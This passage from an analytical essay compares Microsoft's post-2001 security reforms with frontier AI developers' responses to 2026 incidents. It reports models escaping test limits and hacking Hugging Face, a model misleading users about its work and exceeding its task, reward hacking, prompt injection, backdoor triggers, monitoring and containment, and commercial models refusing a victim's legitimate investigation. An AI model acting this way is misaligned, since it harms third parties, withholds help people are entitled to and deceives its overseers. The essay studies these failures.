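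In the long run, the monthly total depends on how many flaws developers add, a number the SDL was designed to reduce. Davuluri wrote that Microsoft is updating the SDL to account for attackers who use AI, and that the company wants to use AI to find flaws before releasing new features. Mozilla's search of Firefox 150 shows the advantage of finding flaws early, because its developers could fix them before any user had installed that version.

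## Whether frontier AI developers face a similar moment

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Frontier AI developers like these, which train the most capable general-purpose models, began to look a little like Microsoft after Code Red. Several writers have compared AI with the software industry of that period, but they point to different similarities.

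Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares Windows 95 to AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Any program on Windows 95 could change any file, which helped both programmers and virus writers. Microsoft could not close off this access without breaking thousands of programs, so it spent years moving customers to a different system. Agents are similarly open because they can't reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's in an email or on a web page. Researchers demonstrated 14 attacks of this kind on assistants that used Google's Gemini model. The article also gives a good reason to doubt the comparison, which is that engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, while nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI.

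Ivezic (2026) compares institutions instead of designs in *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*. He thinks AI safety is roughly where cybersecurity was in 2001, when vendors wanted to be the only judges of flaws in their own products. Outside testers, public CVE numbers and breach-reporting laws gradually ended that, although all three often fail. AI developers still build the models, test them or pay someone else to, and mostly decide for themselves when to disclose an incident.

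*Security Mindset*, an essay by a software-security practitioner, reports that in the writer's experience, the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security, mainly through incentives. The writer expects the same to be true of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One person's experience is limited evidence, but it fits Microsoft's improvement after Gates's order and its later lapse.

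### Harm that people could see

OpenAI's incident began in a test of how well its models could hack. Several models found an unknown vulnerability, got around the limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that held data related to the test, according to Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to Fortune (2026). Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that investigators agree that OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 agents for weeks and that some of them carried out the attack.

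Axios points out in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety guardrails for the test. This makes the incident weaker evidence about the products customers use. But in *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, admits that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that three Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems, the first in April. Ivezic explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its outside testing partner, had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. Neither company noticed for about three months. Anthropic disclosed another case in September, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

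The AI incidents affected far fewer organisations than the worms of 2001 to 2003 and, according to published accounts, did limited damage. They alarmed people because of what the models had managed to do and because the developers had missed it. Fortune (2026) reports that some AI security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to much stricter regulation even though it did little measurable harm to the public.

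### Pressure from buyers and staff

The nearest equivalent in 2026 to Gartner's warning about Microsoft's web server came from Microsoft, which uses advanced AI models and supplies them to other companies. On 10 October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to assume that a model is compromised "and contain it from the start", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*. He also wanted independent audits and warned against relying on a single model for critical decisions. He did not advise companies to stop buying AI, which would have hurt Microsoft's sales.

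There is little sign that buyers left. Reported revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing through the incidents, and both companies were preparing to go public at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars. Few customers abandoned Microsoft's web server in 2001 either, but they had suffered from its flaws. Most AI customers only read about incidents in tests run by others, so they had less reason to complain.

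Employees put more pressure on AI companies than customers did. More than 1,300 people at frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over fears that the industry was building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. At Microsoft in 2001, security staff were still arguing with product groups that didn't want to fix reported flaws.

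The employees' support may not persuade outsiders. Olson (2026) finds in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from it. President Trump suggested that the executives asking for a slower pace had other motives, and some sceptics think OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay selling shares.

### What the companies stopped and changed

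The table sets the companies' main responses beside the Microsoft steps they most resemble.

| Step in 2026 | Closest Microsoft step | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run | The 2002 halt on new Windows code | Covered selected high-risk work and was shorter |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until it has more safeguards | The same | OpenAI alone judges when the safeguards are good enough |
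| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A Final Security Review that withholds approval | No outsider could have forced the decision |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | The Windows push | Far fewer people, though Anthropic is a much smaller company |
| September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | The Gates memo | He can give orders only to his own staff |
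| September: OpenAI proposes safety cases for training | The SDL's checks during development | Only a proposal |

OpenAI's August pause is surprising because, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes, a possible share sale and growing competition would normally push a developer to speed up. But the pause was not a general halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

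The two companies' engineers also had different work to do during their pauses. In 2002 the Windows developers looked for kinds of mistake their trainers could describe exactly, such as code that copied data without checking its length. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI could work on monitoring and containment much as any software company would, but nobody could give its staff a list of alignment errors to search for.

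OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert its security and safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built something similar. Like the GS check in Microsoft's compiler, these tools limit the damage without removing the cause.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best parallel to the Final Security Review. In testing, the model too often misled users about what it had done and went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it had not met the required standard in either respect, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Lipner and Howard never reported how many products the SDL had delayed, so outsiders know more about this decision than about any release Microsoft held back in the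 SDL's early years.

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also backed a slower pace within the day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, two of the most powerful people in the industry, rejected a coordinated slowdown and argued that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Amodei had to persuade his competitors, whereas Gates could order 8,500 people to stop writing features.

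### Rules and reviewers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is somewhat like the SDL's bug bar, since the company writes down in advance which dangers call for which response. According to OpenAI, a model at the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework therefore required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that requirement before knowing how much it would lose by following it.

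The companies can also rewrite these rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It told Axios in August that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed, and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Kahn (2026) reports that within two weeks Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its own training. OpenAI, meanwhile, was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. Under the SDL, teams could not relax their bug bars, but Microsoft could have weakened the SDL itself at any time. In this respect the AI companies' rules are no less binding than Microsoft's were.

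The Final Security Review took place shortly before release, which would be too late for some AI risks. The July attack, for example, happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Developers could check for such risks earlier by using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start drafting a safety case when they plan a training run, keep it up to date, and not deploy the model until the case has passed an internal review. OpenAI's September proposal would apply safety cases to training itself. But they could turn into paperwork, as threat models and attestations sometimes did, unless a reviewer has the power to reject weak ones.

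Few reviewers have the power to delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators early access to models, but access alone doesn't give them that power. Anthropic's tests with Irregular, an outside company, still went wrong. Ivezic also objects that developers choose and pay their evaluators, the same objection Anderson had to the Common Criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body, which would resemble the vendors' association SAFECode more than an independent regulator.

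Governments could supply the missing power. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. The article compares these organisations to financial auditors. According to Parekh, the US government has already used blunter methods, keeping Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricting OpenAI's.

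The government mostly relies on cooperation, however. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Ten days later, after another disclosure by Anthropic, a new White House task force warned developers to report incidents immediately but specified no penalty.

Gates now wants compulsory rules for AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his reaction to voluntary measures: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" Trustworthy Computing was also self-regulation. His two positions are compatible if AI can do far more harm than a computer worm, but Microsoft's later security failures are another reason not to rely on voluntary programmes.

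### Published results

Developers have published some unflattering information. OpenAI released two technical reports on the July attack and let three staff members from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate it. Microsoft, by contrast, took six months in 2023 and 2024 to correct its public explanation of the stolen signing key.

DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, by a former OpenAI safety employee, credits OpenAI with starting the investigation but criticizes the company for limiting its scope. It also says that OpenAI did not disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and that the company allegedly pressed employees to limit an inquiry into that incident, which OpenAI disputes. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed fewer details than OpenAI. The writer's non-profit graded the frontier companies' safety practices and gave none better than a C-plus, but it also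 campaigns for a slower pace, so it is not a neutral judge.

No public measure yet shows whether models are becoming safer. Incident counts, like vulnerability counts, depend partly on how hard people look. Anthropic's cases came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, so more reports in the autumn could mean that models were behaving worse, that developers were looking harder, or both. A developer could instead publish how often its agents exceed their permissions in a fixed set of tests that an outside body runs on every new model. This would be closer to Kaminsky's fuzzing of old and new versions of Office.

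### Locating and removing a learned behaviour

Howard could explain the flaw behind Conficker step by step, and installing Microsoft's update removed it. But nobody writes an AI model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a huge number of values until the model's outputs score well, so there is often no single place to make a correction. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, note that static analysis would find bugs in the program that trains a model, but not in the model itself.

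*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Programmers can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop models from misidentifying slightly altered images, with little progress. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that such problems don't suit a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Retraining may make an unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and the behaviour may return in the developer's next model.

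OpenAI and Anthropic have partly explained the 2026 incidents, both naming their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, sometimes in ways its trainers didn't intend, such as cheating on a test. A developer can repair an environment that rewards cheating, much as Microsoft added a check to its tools after a post-mortem. But the repair may not stop a model that has already learned to cheat, and faulty environments may not be the only cause.

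Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 100,000, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks, it will exceed its permissions in about 100 of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment under all the conditions in which people will use a model, and that even nearly perfect alignment may not be enough.

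AI differs less from software when whole products are compared than when single flaws are, because Microsoft never removed every vulnerability either and relied partly on mitigations. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends that AI researchers adopt this part of cybersecurity practice, including overlapping defences, constant updates, and systems that can recover when defences fail.

### Racing instead of waiting

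Microsoft could halt development in 2002 because most Windows customers would wait. AI developers can't count on their customers to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among developers that they may soon have to slow down, but that none can risk doing it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated than if they both acted selfishly. The table shows one developer's gains, with invented numbers.

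| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both developers race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both slowed down. If an inspector could detect racing and impose a penalty of 2, racing would bring 2 if the rival slows down and −1 if it doesn't, so slowing down would be better either way. This is why the developers want the government to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, as experts told Fortune. An agreement nobody can check would not change the payoffs in the first table, so both developers would still race.

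The dilemma doesn't rule out every pause. OpenAI stopped some training without waiting for its rivals, just as Microsoft's .NET team stopped work in 2001 despite competition from Java. Both pauses were short, and a company can accept a delay of a few weeks much more easily than the loss of a whole generation of models.

### Who gets hurt

The companies hit by Code Red had paid for Windows, and their complaints reached Microsoft's sales staff. Hugging Face was a victim of someone else's test. Its chief executive asked OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' actions and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. As of 1 August, Ivezic could find no public commitment to either. Other victims, such as the police force that received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model, had even less influence. By Anderson's reasoning about incentives, this situation is probably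 worse than the software market of 2001.

Some possible harms from AI could not be undone either. Restarting a server removed Code Red, and Microsoft learned from each worm in time to prepare for the next. Gates worries that a few people with advanced AI could create a new pathogen. Olson (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him mocking the idea that lawsuits are enough regulation: "Say you kill 100 million people. You want to use a lawsuit?" If he is right about the danger, developers can't rely on the SDL's practice of learning from failures after release, because the first serious failure might do too much harm.

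Critics reply that people who issue such warnings exaggerate the risk, and that AI's benefits for medicine and productivity outweigh it. They are right that nobody has seen harm on this scale from AI, whereas Microsoft was responding to damage that had already happened. But waiting for similar proof makes sense only if people can recover from the first large incident.

### What developers can already borrow

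Developers need to protect AI software from attackers, who might steal a model, corrupt its training data or slip instructions into a document it reads. Separately, they need to make models behave as intended when nobody is attacking them. The July incident was mainly a failure of this second job, because no intruder told the models to attack Hugging Face. *Building Trust* (2024) also distinguishes security flaws in AI from safety problems, which call for different expertise, but recommends that the teams responsible for each share information.

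The SDL's methods apply most directly to security. NIST's 2024 supplement for generative AI extends the agency's secure development framework to the training and testing of models. Its recommendations include checking training data for signs of poisoning (deliberate corruption) and protecting a model's weights, the learned values that determine how it behaves. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* covers the risks at each stage of development and is written both for security staff who don't know AI and for AI developers who don't know security.

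Microsoft (2026) explains why its own SDL needs changes for AI. The older process assumes clear trust boundaries, but an AI system may mix a user's request, a web page and the output of another program in one stream of text. Training data can also act as a hidden password. If an attacker teaches a login system to accept a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle, anyone with the picture can get in. Microsoft's SDL for AI covers six areas:

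- threat modeling for AI
- monitoring of what AI systems do
- protection for the data they keep in memory
- identities and limited permissions for agents
- procedures for releasing models
- ways to shut a system down safely

In February 2026 Microsoft promised detailed guidance on each of these in the following months. Its announcement includes no results, so it is evidence of Microsoft's plans but not of safer AI.

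*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) recommends starting from the assets a company needs to protect, because an intruder doesn't have to attack the model directly. A flaw in the ordinary software around a model can give an intruder control over its decisions. STRIDE and a data flow diagram would still reveal many such flaws.

Ee and colleagues go further and propose an SDL-style lifecycle for all of frontier AI development, with phases for planning, data collection, training and alignment, evaluation, staged deployment, and monitoring in use. They found in 2023 that the leading developers' voluntary commitments lacked, among other things, a pre-deployment review based on risk assessment results. The list of phases is useful, but a developer can't use it to decide what to do when an evaluation reveals deception that nobody knows how to remove. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices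 in AI development*, warn that security practices have made claims about AI safety seem acceptable even though the available tools can test a model's trustworthiness only imperfectly.

Containment helps with both jobs. For example, a team designing a travel-booking agent could draw a trust boundary around the model and treat it like an unknown visitor to a website. Ordinary software outside the boundary would cap the agent's spending, ask a person to approve unusual purchases and keep a log that the agent can't change. These controls work whether an attacker has tricked the model or it has learned bad behavior in training. Nadella's advice to treat models as possible insider threats follows the same logic. But an agent that needs approval for everything isn't much use, and the software that contains it can have vulnerabilities, as OpenAI found in July. Better containment therefore depends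 partly on reducing vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which the SDL was designed to do.

Restrictions on a model's behaviour can also hinder security work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the July attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and analysed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions in hours. Administrators had a similar problem with the new Windows firewall in 2004, but they could open a port, whereas Hugging Face had no quick way to prove to another company's model that it was the victim.
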